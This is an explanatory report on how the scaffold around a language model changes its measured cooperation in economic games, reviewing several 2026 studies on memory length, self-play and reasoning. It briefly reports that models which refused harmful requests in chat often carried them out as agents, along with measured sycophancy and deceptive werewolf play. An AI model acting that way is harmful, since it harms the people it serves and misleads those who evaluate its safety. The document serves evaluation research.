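# Scaffold sensitivity and the attribution of strategic dispositions to language models

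## What does it mean to call a language model cooperative, and what is a scaffold?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and produces text in reply. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and after training they normally stay fixed. In recent years, researchers have had these models play the games that economists use to study people. They count how often a model helps or exploits the other player, and often conclude that it has a character trait, such as being cooperative or selfish. These conclusions matter in practice because companies are starting to use models as agents that buy and negotiate on people's behalf.

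To play a game, a language model needs a program that describes the game, supplies the record of earlier rounds and turns the model's reply into a move. This program is called the scaffold. Scaffold sensitivity is the change in measured behaviour when researchers alter the scaffold but not the model's weights. The larger this change, the less researchers can learn about the model from a single experiment.

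### The games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

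A player scores more points by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, they score 1 point each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player cooperates.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. In symbols, *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*′ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative *s*′ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and *s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Equilibrium play is choosing according to one's strategy in a Nash equilibrium.

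The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which three players each have one point and either keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally among all three. Each contributed point brings the group 1.5 points but returns only 0.5 to the player who gave it. Everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but each player still does better by keeping the point and taking a share of the pool, which economists call free-riding.

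Repeated play can sustain cooperation because players can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting immediately yields 5 in the current round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, although permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

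If the players know which round is the last, this support for cooperation disappears. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a rational player defects there. Players who expect this have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People follow it only partly. In the laboratory experiments that Affonso cites, cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10 and 20%. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the game repeats and whether the players know when it ends.

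### The scaffold

A formula from the Concordia contest, a 2024 competition for language-model agents, separates the two parts of a player:

policy = LLM(*f*(observation))

The observation is whatever the game sends to the player. The function *f* is the scaffold (also called a harness), the code and fixed text around the model that determine what information it receives and retains, and what actions it can take. LLM is the model, meaning the trained network with its fixed weights. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It belongs to the whole system, which is the model together with one particular scaffold. An experimenter observes only the policy. When two policies differ, the cause may lie in the model, in *f*, or in how the two interact.

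In round seven of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a program using a bare prompt of the kind Affonso used sends the model one message in three blocks. The first gives the payoffs, the number of rounds and two options with neutral labels such as J and F. The second lists what both players did in rounds one to six, and the third asks for a choice. The program then searches the model's reply for a J or an F and uses that letter as the move. Even this very thin scaffold reflects decisions to show the model every past round and to tell it how many rounds there are.

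The same round can also be played in a scaffold with memory, reflection and a tool. The program stores the result of round six, then retrieves the last three rounds and a note the model wrote earlier about how the other player reacts to defection. In the first call, the reflection step, the program asks the model to review its previous move. In the second, it gives the model that review and offers it a calculator for expected points. The model writes a request, the program runs the calculation, and a third call presents the result and asks for a move. The same weights produced every reply, but before its final answer the model has read a selective record of the game, a review of its previous move and the calculated expected points, whereas the bare prompt contained only the full record.

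Researchers differ on where the model ends and the scaffold begins. They disagree, for example, about the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. Developers include system prompts in their chat products, so the "model" that most people know includes one. A researcher using a programming interface can replace that prompt or leave it out. Affonso sent none, while Tewolde and colleagues used one to specify the form of the answer.

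The reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text a model generates before it answers, is harder to classify. Affonso counts Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without "thinking" as two of 25 models, and Tewolde and colleagues likewise list Gemini 3 Flash twice among six. This is defensible because developers train their models to use the setting and no value of it is neutral. But it makes any effect of the setting a difference between models, when the same effect could equally count as scaffold sensitivity. The choice makes little difference in Affonso's data, where Haiku cooperated in 39.8% of decisions without thinking and 39.3% with it. The simplest rule is that anything an experimenter can change without changing the weights belongs to the scaffold, which would include both the system prompt and the effort setting.

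### Tendency and ability

To call a language model cooperative is to attribute a strategic disposition to it, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way towards other players. This differs from a capability, which is what a system can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction mathematically, using the word "propensity" for a tendency. In a standard model of capability, the chance of success at a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is ability, *b* is difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model. The paper's model of propensity multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so the chance of success peaks inside a band and drops on either side.

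Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious player takes the first option and a reckless player takes the third, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

A model's play in a game depends on both ability and disposition. Working out that defection has the higher payoff in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma takes ability, while acting on that result is a matter of disposition. Tewolde and colleagues found that in some replies GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly identified one action as best whatever the others did, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A lack of ability can also be mistaken for a disposition, because a model that loses track of the game's history may make moves that look vindictive or generous but are only mistakes.

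### An early verdict on GPT-4

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, ran one of the first large studies of this kind. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 types of two-player, two-option game for ten rounds each. The program sent the rules and the history, and allowed a reply of only one token, roughly one short word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they paired GPT-4 with a scripted player that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, and the researchers called it "particularly unforgiving". It behaved the same way when they changed the order of the options, their labels and the unit of payment. They concluded that such patterns were broad tendencies and did not depend on individual prompts.

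Two further experiments in the same paper complicate that conclusion. When the prompt added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round three. The second experiment used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve it by taking turns. Against a scripted player that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, although when asked, it correctly predicted the other player's alternation from round five. Akata and colleagues then had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate in round six. The weights were the same throughout. The added prediction step is part of the scaffold, and it let the model use an ability that it had not used in the one-token format.

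The label is also open to question. The game had a known end, so constant defection was equilibrium play, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4's moves could be described as either unforgiving or rational.

### Two studies from 2026 that seem to disagree

Affonso kept the three-block prompt and extended the method to 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. The models differed little in games of coordination and strategic depth. In cooperation games, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso identifies the developer as the best predictor of cooperation and describes the results as "strategic personalities" produced by training. This claim is about the models themselves and does not mention scaffolds.

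The evidence for the developer's role is descriptive. The developers' ranges overlap heavily, with Anthropic's models at 39.3 to 71.5%, Google's at 8.3 to 56.8% and OpenAI's at 1.5 to 53.7%. Affonso notes that formal tests would lack statistical power with so few models per developer. The models also faced different opponents. Nine of the more expensive models, including the four most cooperative, played only scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The 16 cheaper models also played each other and themselves.

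That matters because most of these models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated 68.5% and 5.1% of the time. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku's two rates had stayed the same, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of about 37%, and the gap between the models would have shrunk from 31 percentage points to 17. This calculation is rough, since some scripted opponents respond to the model's own play, but it suggests that a good part of the gap comes from how often each model's opponents cooperated.

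Tewolde and colleagues found much less cooperation. They tested the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and two other social dilemmas, games that set individual gain against collective welfare. When the games were played once, with nothing added, every recent model defected consistently, most often in 100% of cases. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it kept its point rather than contributing it in roughly 80% of decisions in the public goods game.

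| | Affonso | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 25, counting thinking variants separately | Six, counting Gemini 3 Flash twice |
| Games behind the result | Ten cooperation games, pooled | Four social dilemmas |
| Length | Mostly ten rounds, with the end announced | One round |
| Opponents | Scripted strategies; for 16 models also other models and copies | The six models in every combination |
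| Goal in the prompt | None in the printed example | Maximise your own total points |
| Form of the answer | One option | A probability for each option |

Two models appear in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain the conflicting results. Under Affonso's conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69.0% of decisions and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%, but both defected consistently in the one-round games.

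The length of the game probably explains most of it. Tewolde and colleagues also let their models play repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two, so the average payoff equals 1 plus the cooperation rate. That average rose from 1.10 points in the single round to 1.77 under repetition, which means cooperation rose from about 10% to about 77%. The average payoff in the public goods game rose far less, from 1.02 to 1.17 points out of a possible 1.5.

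Affonso's round-by-round figures partly fit this explanation. The last round of a game with a known end resembles a single-round game because no later rounds can be affected. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round nine to zero in round ten. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32.2% of final rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 56.9%, so game length alone doesn't explain the Claude models' behavior.

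The instruction to maximise one's own points is a plausible candidate, because it tells the model which goal to pursue. The behaviour of a model that follows it may reflect obedience more than how the model would treat others if it were not given a goal. A record of nine earlier rounds, many of them cooperative, could also make the model more likely to cooperate in the tenth. Neither study varied the instruction by itself. Affonso planned to test different goal framings but did not run them at scale.

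Among these differences, the number of rounds is part of the game, while the stated goal, the displayed history and the form of the answer are parts of the scaffold and enter through *f*. Reading either result as a fact about Claude or Gemini in general relies on scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's behaviour in one set-up carries over to another. Both studies used thin scaffolds, without a reflection step or tools, and Tewolde and colleagues leave agents that rely on scaffolds to future work.

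## Why might a result from one scaffold fail to hold in another?

Scaffold-generalization comes from a critique of safety tests by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. Many such tests describe a scenario to a bare model, offer a few actions and ask which it would take. Researchers then draw conclusions about agents that run on the same model. This inference works only if behaviour stays the same when the model's inputs, outputs, interactions with its environment and internal processing all change, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider unlikely. They discuss questionnaires rather than games, but a one-letter answer to a description of the Prisoner's Dilemma has much the same form.

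### Four differences between a bare model and an agent

A questionnaire gives the model the relevant facts in a few sentences, while an agent often has to find them among emails, files and chat messages. In a game experiment, the prompt lists the payoffs. A purchasing agent in a similar conflict with a supplier would have to work out from old invoices and messages that both sides gain from honest dealing and that each could gain more by cheating. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inputs matter because models tend to change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not, which is known as prompt sensitivity. In the studies they cite, larger models and models with additional training still had this problem.

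Scaffolds also differ in what they allow a model to do. Affonso's models could only name one of two options, but an agent with an email account could also propose a deal, ask for a deposit or stop trading with the supplier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about dates and times, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%.

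Questionnaires usually end after one answer, whereas agents keep interacting with their environment. In a repeated game, each move affects what the other player does next, so one early defection can start a long series of retaliations. Models also become less reliable over long exchanges, possibly because earlier errors in the transcript make later ones more likely.

Finally, a scaffold can change a model's internal processing by making it plan, take notes or reason before it acts. A small example is the prediction step that led GPT-4 to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate in the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.

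Most of these figures measure ability, so they show that a scaffold can help a model solve more problems, but not that it changes how the model treats other players. The closest evidence about dispositions comes from experiments with harmful requests. Models that usually refused such requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a prompt designed to get around their safety training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call both their arguments and their evidence preliminary, and they regard scaffold-generalization as an open empirical question.

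### What a scaffold can change

To interpret a change in cooperation, researchers need to know whether the new scaffold changed the game, the player's competence, or the cues in the prompt, or whether the difference is random noise.

In game theory, a game is defined partly by what each player knows when choosing and which actions are available. A scaffold that hides past moves or adds an option to leave therefore creates a different game, even if the payoff table is the same. Experimenters can make such changes without noticing. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models safety questions, most of them multiple-choice, both directly and through three scaffolds. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits each question into parts, answers them in separate calls and then combines the results. Gringras inspected 150 of these runs and found answer options in 75 of the original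 questions, but in at most five of the prompts at any given position (first call, second call and so on). In most of those calls, the model was answering an open-ended question.

A scaffold can also affect a model's competence. With a calculator, notes or more room to reason, a model may find a move that serves a goal it already had. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that some test conditions, such as a limit on output length, may keep a model from using an ability it has.

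Textual cues are features of the prompt that don't affect the payoffs, information or available actions. One scaffold might call the other player a "partner" and another an "opponent". Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A player with stable goals who understood both versions would have made the same choices in each.

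Random noise arises because models usually choose each word partly by chance, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature. The same system can therefore make different moves in response to the same prompt, and an apparent difference between two scaffolds may be due to chance alone. Repeating the whole game many times reduces this problem, but counting every round as a separate observation does not, because the rounds within a game influence one another.

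Changing one setting in a scaffold often has several effects at once. A scaffold that displays 80 past rounds instead of two gives the player more information, but also a longer text to keep track of and many more mentions of cooperation or defection.

### Playing without memory

Changing the history length, the number of past rounds that the scaffold shows the model, changes the game in a way that can look like a change in disposition. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) describes a simple reciprocal player by its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, *p*_C, and after the other player defects, *p*_D. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, has the values (1, 0), and constant defection has (0, 0).

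If the history length is zero, the model can't tell whether the other player cooperated or defected, so *p*_C must equal *p*_D. The model can still always cooperate or always defect, but it can't play tit-for-tat, whatever its disposition.

When neither player has any memory, the strategic reason to cooperate also disappears, because nobody can punish a defection in later rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues give a general condition for a version of the game in which cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. A strategy of this simple type can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium only if

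*p*_C = 1 and *p*_D ≤ 1 − *c*/*b*.

Since *c*/*b* is greater than zero, *p*_D has to be less than 1. No strategy with *p*_C = *p*_D can satisfy both conditions.

The result is different if only one player lacks memory. Against an opponent who remembers and plays tit-for-tat, a player without memory does best by always cooperating, provided the game is likely enough to continue.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in four repeated social dilemmas, including a condition in which the scaffold showed no past rounds. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, up to 500 rounds, and the prompt included an instruction to aim for long-term rewards. With no history, cooperation was close to zero in the public goods game and in the trust game, where players have to rely on others to return what they are given. When the scaffold showed the last two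 rounds, cooperation rose sharply in most models.

A model that follows a single rule, to cooperate with players who have cooperated and otherwise protect itself, could defect when it has no memory and cooperate when it does. These results therefore don't show that memory changed the models from selfish to cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved roughly this way in Affonso's games, but we can't infer from those games what it would do without a record of play. Defection at history length zero is compatible with both a selfish and a reciprocal disposition. Cooperation at history length zero would be more informative because reciprocity could not explain it.

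### When the opponent changes too

In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, all the players in a game were copies of the same model with the same history length. This arrangement, called self-play, makes the effect of a scaffold harder to interpret because changing the scaffold changes every player at once, and each player then responds to the others' new behaviour.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has *p*_C = 0.95 and *p*_D = 0.10 in one scaffold, and a second scaffold lowers *p*_C to 0.85. Against a scripted opponent that cooperates in 80% of rounds whatever the model does, the model's cooperation rate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 78%, in the first scaffold and 70% in the second. In self-play, the long-run cooperation rate *x* has to satisfy

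*x* = *p*_C*x* + *p*_D(1 − *x*), so *x* = *p*_D / (1 − *p*_C + *p*_D).

This gives about 67% in the first scaffold and 40% in the second.

| | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the scripted opponent | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| In self-play | 67% | 40% | 27 points |

The model's responses change in the same way in both rows. But in self-play, each extra defection makes the other copy more likely to defect, which in turn affects the first copy.

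A model's results against itself can differ greatly from its results against others. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but every pairing with an 8-billion-parameter model, which usually defected, ended in mutual defection. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, a hidden minority that tries to mislead the other players, and won 89% of its games against other models but 37% against copies of itself.

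Self-play is a reasonable test for anyone planning to deploy many copies of one system together. But to isolate the scaffold's effect on a single player, researchers must keep the opponent fixed, for example by using a scripted strategy or changing the scaffold of only one copy. Liu and colleagues also ran games between players with unequal history lengths.

### How a ranking can reverse

Scaffold effects cause the most trouble for comparisons between models when they differ from one model to another. Suppose researchers measure the cooperation rates of two models in two scaffolds and obtain these invented results:

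| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
| Model B | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Average | 70% | 42.5% | −27.5 points |

A study that used only scaffold 1 would report that A is more cooperative by 20 percentage points, while one that used only scaffold 2 would report that B is more cooperative by 25 points. Both studies could be careful and repeatable, but neither could detect the reversal. Running thousands more games in scaffold 1 would only make the estimate of the 20-point gap more precise.

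The ranking reverses because of a model-by-scaffold interaction: A's rate fell by 45 points more than B's. If both models had fallen by the average of 27.5 points, A would still have led, 52.5% to 32.5%.

Gringras found a similar reversal in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 gave non-sycophantic answers to 49.0% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 42.5%. Under map-reduce, Opus fell to 32.2% and GPT-5.2 rose to 45.8%. Opus's lead under direct prompting is less certain than GPT-5.2's under map-reduce. With about 500 questions, Opus's 6.5-point lead is only about twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), while GPT-5.2's 13.6-point lead is more than four times its standard error.

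Many scaffolds will not cause such a reversal. Opus stayed ahead in Gringras's other two scaffolds, one of which gave the model simple tools, while the other called it a second time to criticise its first answer. Each of these two lowered scores by only 0.8 points, averaged over all models and safety tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on tasks such as coding and web navigation. The estimates range from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

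### Method variance and parallel forms

Psychologists use the term "method variance" for differences in scores that come from how a trait is measured rather than from the trait itself. If a questionnaire and an observer rank the same people differently on extraversion, some of the difference may be due to the method.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a large effect of this kind in language models. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more in the abstract, then had them choose between actions in concrete dilemmas, and measured how well the two rankings of values agreed. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, it rose to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in both parts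 brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models, partly because the researchers left those answers out of the rankings and few choices remained. A researcher could conclude that Llama's choices matched its stated values fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which answers were allowed.

The corresponding check in psychology is parallel-forms reliability, which Lin defines for language models as the consistency of scores across prompts with the same meaning that are meant to measure the same thing. It differs from repeatability, because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt but may give a different one when the option labels change.

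Low reliability also limits what a score can predict. The correlation between a test and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If cooperation rates had a parallel-forms reliability of 0.40, their correlation with behaviour in real negotiations could be at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the underlying relationship were perfect.

Two scaffolds are parallel forms of a test only if they present the same game. If results change when a scaffold uses the word "opponent" instead of "partner", that is a sign of unreliable measurement. Adding memory changes the problem the player faces, so a different result may not indicate unreliable measurement in that case.

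### Is it surprising that behaviour changes with the game?

A game theorist could object that much of this is to be expected. People also behave differently when they can't identify a cheat or will never meet the other player again, and we don't conclude from this that they lack a stable character. If a scaffold changes the information or the available actions, different behaviour may be the correct response for a player with the same goals.

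This objection is right about the zero-memory case, but it supports only a conditional claim, such as "model A reciprocates when it can see the previous round". Readers are likely to take a single cooperation rate to mean that model A is cooperative in general, which the objection doesn't support. The objection also doesn't apply when the scaffold changes only the labels or the layout, because the game is then the same. If models A and B both moved to the same new game, that change alone doesn't explain why A's cooperation fell by 50 points and B's by five. The two models must have responded differently, whether because of their goals, competence or sensitivity to cues.

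Researchers can test how much of a difference between scaffolds comes from a change in the task. Gringras reran the map-reduce scaffold on 200 questions about bias and factual accuracy, adding the answer options and an instruction to consider them to every call. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost score for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The missing options probably explain much of the loss for most of the models, although the added instruction may have helped too.

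The objection also holds only if the model understood both games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that a model may appear cooperative because it is not competent enough to pursue its own goal, which could give false reassurance about its safety. Suppose a model with a selfish goal chooses at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can't work out which move serves that goal. It will cooperate 50% of the time. If a new scaffold adds a calculator and the rate drops to 5%, the scaffold has helped the model act on the goal it already had, though it may seem to have made the model selfish.

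The Foundation based this concern partly on research from 2024, which found that agents were not very strategic. The concern applies less to recent models in simple games, since the ones Tewolde and colleagues tested consistently defected in single-round games. Mistakes are still a plausible explanation in longer games and more complicated scaffolds. One way to check is to add a game with the same layout in which cooperating also earns the player more points. A model that interprets the payoffs correctly and plays to earn points should cooperate almost every time. If a model cooperates in only about half of its decisions in this added game, its cooperation rate in the original game is poor evidence of a cooperative disposition.

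## How much does memory change measured cooperation?

Every scaffold for a repeated game sets how many past rounds the model sees. Liu and colleagues tested nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 rounds, without changing the weights or the rules of the game. No player can reciprocate at length 0, so the informative comparisons start at one or two rounds.

### Two rounds or eighty

All seven models in the experiment have publicly available weights. They range in size from Mistral-7B, with 7 billion weights, to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion, so none is among today's strongest models. In self-play, each model wrote out its reasoning before every move and completed three runs per condition.

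The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In this trust game, both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points and mutual defection earns each 4, but defecting against a cooperator can earn 20. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. Each player therefore wants to claim slightly less than the other, and in equilibrium both claim 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

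Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game pairings, which Liu and colleagues call the "memory curse". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of decisions with a history of two rounds and in 20.6% with a history of 80. Most of the fall came between three rounds (84.9%) and five (36.2%). A model's sensitivity to history length could also depend on the game. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every length from 1 to 80, but in the trust game its rate fell from 92.7% at two rounds to 7.3% at 80.

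Liu and colleagues classify the other ten pairings as stable, with cooperation at 95% or more, but the division is rough. The stable group includes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, even though its cooperation rate dipped to 90.2% at ten rounds. Mistral-7B in the same game is in the falling group, even though its rate fell only three points between two rounds and 80.

The trust game produced the widest range of responses:

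| Cooperation in the trust game | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.1% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 38.7% | 45.0% | 21.3% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.8% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.9% | 28.7% | 8.6% | 3.4% |

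Showing a second round, which adds one line of text, raised Gemma's cooperation rate by 51 points and lowered Llama-3.3's by 49, a model-by-scaffold interaction. The number of rounds shown can also reverse rankings. GPT-OSS-120B was 55 points more cooperative than Mistral at two rounds and 27 points less cooperative at 80.

Three runs per condition are few for games in which one early defection can decide how the rest of the game goes. In the public goods game at 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. In a follow-up test, Liu and colleagues report an average of 21.2% and a standard deviation of 22.3 points for the same condition. The large falls are too big to be chance variation of this kind, but single figures in the table could easily be off by ten points or more.

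### The same rule can give different rates

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that a long history keeps both in the prompt for many rounds, where they provoke further retaliation. This could happen without any change in how the model treats its partner.

Suppose a player cooperates when every round it can see shows mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates half the time. After an accidental defection, two such players have a one-in-four chance of both cooperating in any given round. They return to steady cooperation only after *L* rounds of mutual cooperation in a row, where *L* is the history length, because only then has every defection dropped out of view. The expected wait is (4^*L* − 1)/0.75 rounds, which is 20 when *L* is 2, 84 when *L* is 3 and 1,364 when *L* is 5. In a game of at most 500 rounds, the players would soon recover when *L*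 is 2 or 3, but would usually never recover when *L* is 5.

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed between the same two history lengths, three and five. This doesn't show that the model followed such a rule, but the example shows why a lower cooperation rate at a longer length is weak evidence that a player is less forgiving.

### Is it the length or the content?

A longer history makes the prompt longer and fills it with different events. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, Llama-4-Scout's from 2.2% to 87.9% and Gemma's from 9.5% to 84.0%. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36.3% and Mistral 45.4%. When the researchers left 40 real rounds in place, cooperation fell back to about 11% for Gemma and Llama-4-Scout.

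A long prompt therefore doesn't prevent cooperation by itself, but the test is less clear about what does. All five models cooperated more with the doctored record than with a plain two-round history, by 8 to 47 points. The results should have been similar if the doctored record only removed old defections. The invented rounds also gave both copies false evidence that their partner was reliable. A reciprocal player should respond to that evidence, and each copy's cooperation then encouraged the other's. A record padded with 78 uninformative rounds would have been a cleaner control.

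A second version of the test, in the Traveler's Dilemma, came closer. It compared the all-cooperative record with one that mixed fully cooperative and fully uncooperative rounds, in proportions based on the original play. The change in content affected some models much more than others. With two real rounds left, the mixed record cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8% to 3.1% and Mistral's from 52.4% to 28.8%. Gemma still cooperated 94.5% of the time, and the two Llama models always did.

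### Players with unequal memories

Since self-play exaggerates small changes in behaviour, Liu and colleagues also paired a copy that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory copy cooperated 10 to 28 points more in all five models they tested. This is better evidence about the individual player than the main experiment provides, because the long-memory copy cooperated less even though it had the more cooperative partner.

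Self-play appears to have widened the gap between short and long memory in four of the five models. Gemma's cooperation rates with two and 80 rounds of memory differed by 41.7 points when both players had the same memory length, but by only 20.3 points when players with different lengths were paired in the same game. Mistral was the exception, with a gap of 3.0 points in self-play and 10.3 in the mixed pair.

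The paper reports no trust game runs in which the two copies swapped roles, which is a weakness because it describes the payoffs as depending on a player's role. The public goods game has no roles, and its results were less uniform. In groups with one short-memory and two long-memory players, the short-memory player cooperated far more than the others in GPT-OSS-20B (37.7% against 5.0%) and Mistral (70.6% against 48.8%). The difference was five points for Gemma and less than one for the two Llama models.

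Llama-4-Scout is a clear counterexample to Liu and colleagues' description of distrust as spreading from long-memory players to the rest of the group. Groups with uniform memory cooperated 82.6% of the time when players saw two rounds of history and 45.8% when they saw 80, but both kinds of mixed group cooperated more than either, at 88.7% and 90.1%. Copies that saw 80 rounds cooperated in 89.8% of decisions when one member of the group saw only two. The cooperation rate with an 80-round history therefore depended heavily on who else was playing, although the 45.8% figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

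### Removing the written reasoning

In another follow-up, the prompt told the models to output only their move. At 80 rounds, Llama-3.3 cooperated in 100% of trust-game decisions, compared with 6.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning amplifies the effect of memory, partly because the models list past defections in their reasoning.

The paper's most striking comparisons use, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. The difference is smaller across all 28 pairings of model and game. With reasoning, cooperation fell by more than ten points in 16 pairings when memory increased from two rounds to 80. Without reasoning, it fell by that much in 11, seven of which involved the two GPT-OSS models. OpenAI trained these models to reason before they answer, so an instruction to give no explanation may not have stopped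 them from reasoning. Among the other five models, the count dropped from nine pairings with reasoning to four without it, which supports the conclusion.

Less sensitivity to memory didn't always mean more cooperation, however. At 80 rounds in the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it. The three-round results without reasoning look wrong. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79.2% of the time at three rounds, close to its 71.0% with reasoning, but never contributed at any other length. Other models show similar jumps at three rounds, so those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

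### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also wanted to know why cooperation stayed stable in some pairings. They counted words in the models' reasoning and found more forward-looking language in the stable pairings. At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the words they tracked in stable pairings and 34% in the others. But their forward-looking list includes "mutual benefit" and "maintain cooperat", while the opposing list includes "betray" and "retaliate". Players in a cooperative game would use more terms from the forward-looking list and fewer from the opposing one, whatever caused the cooperation.

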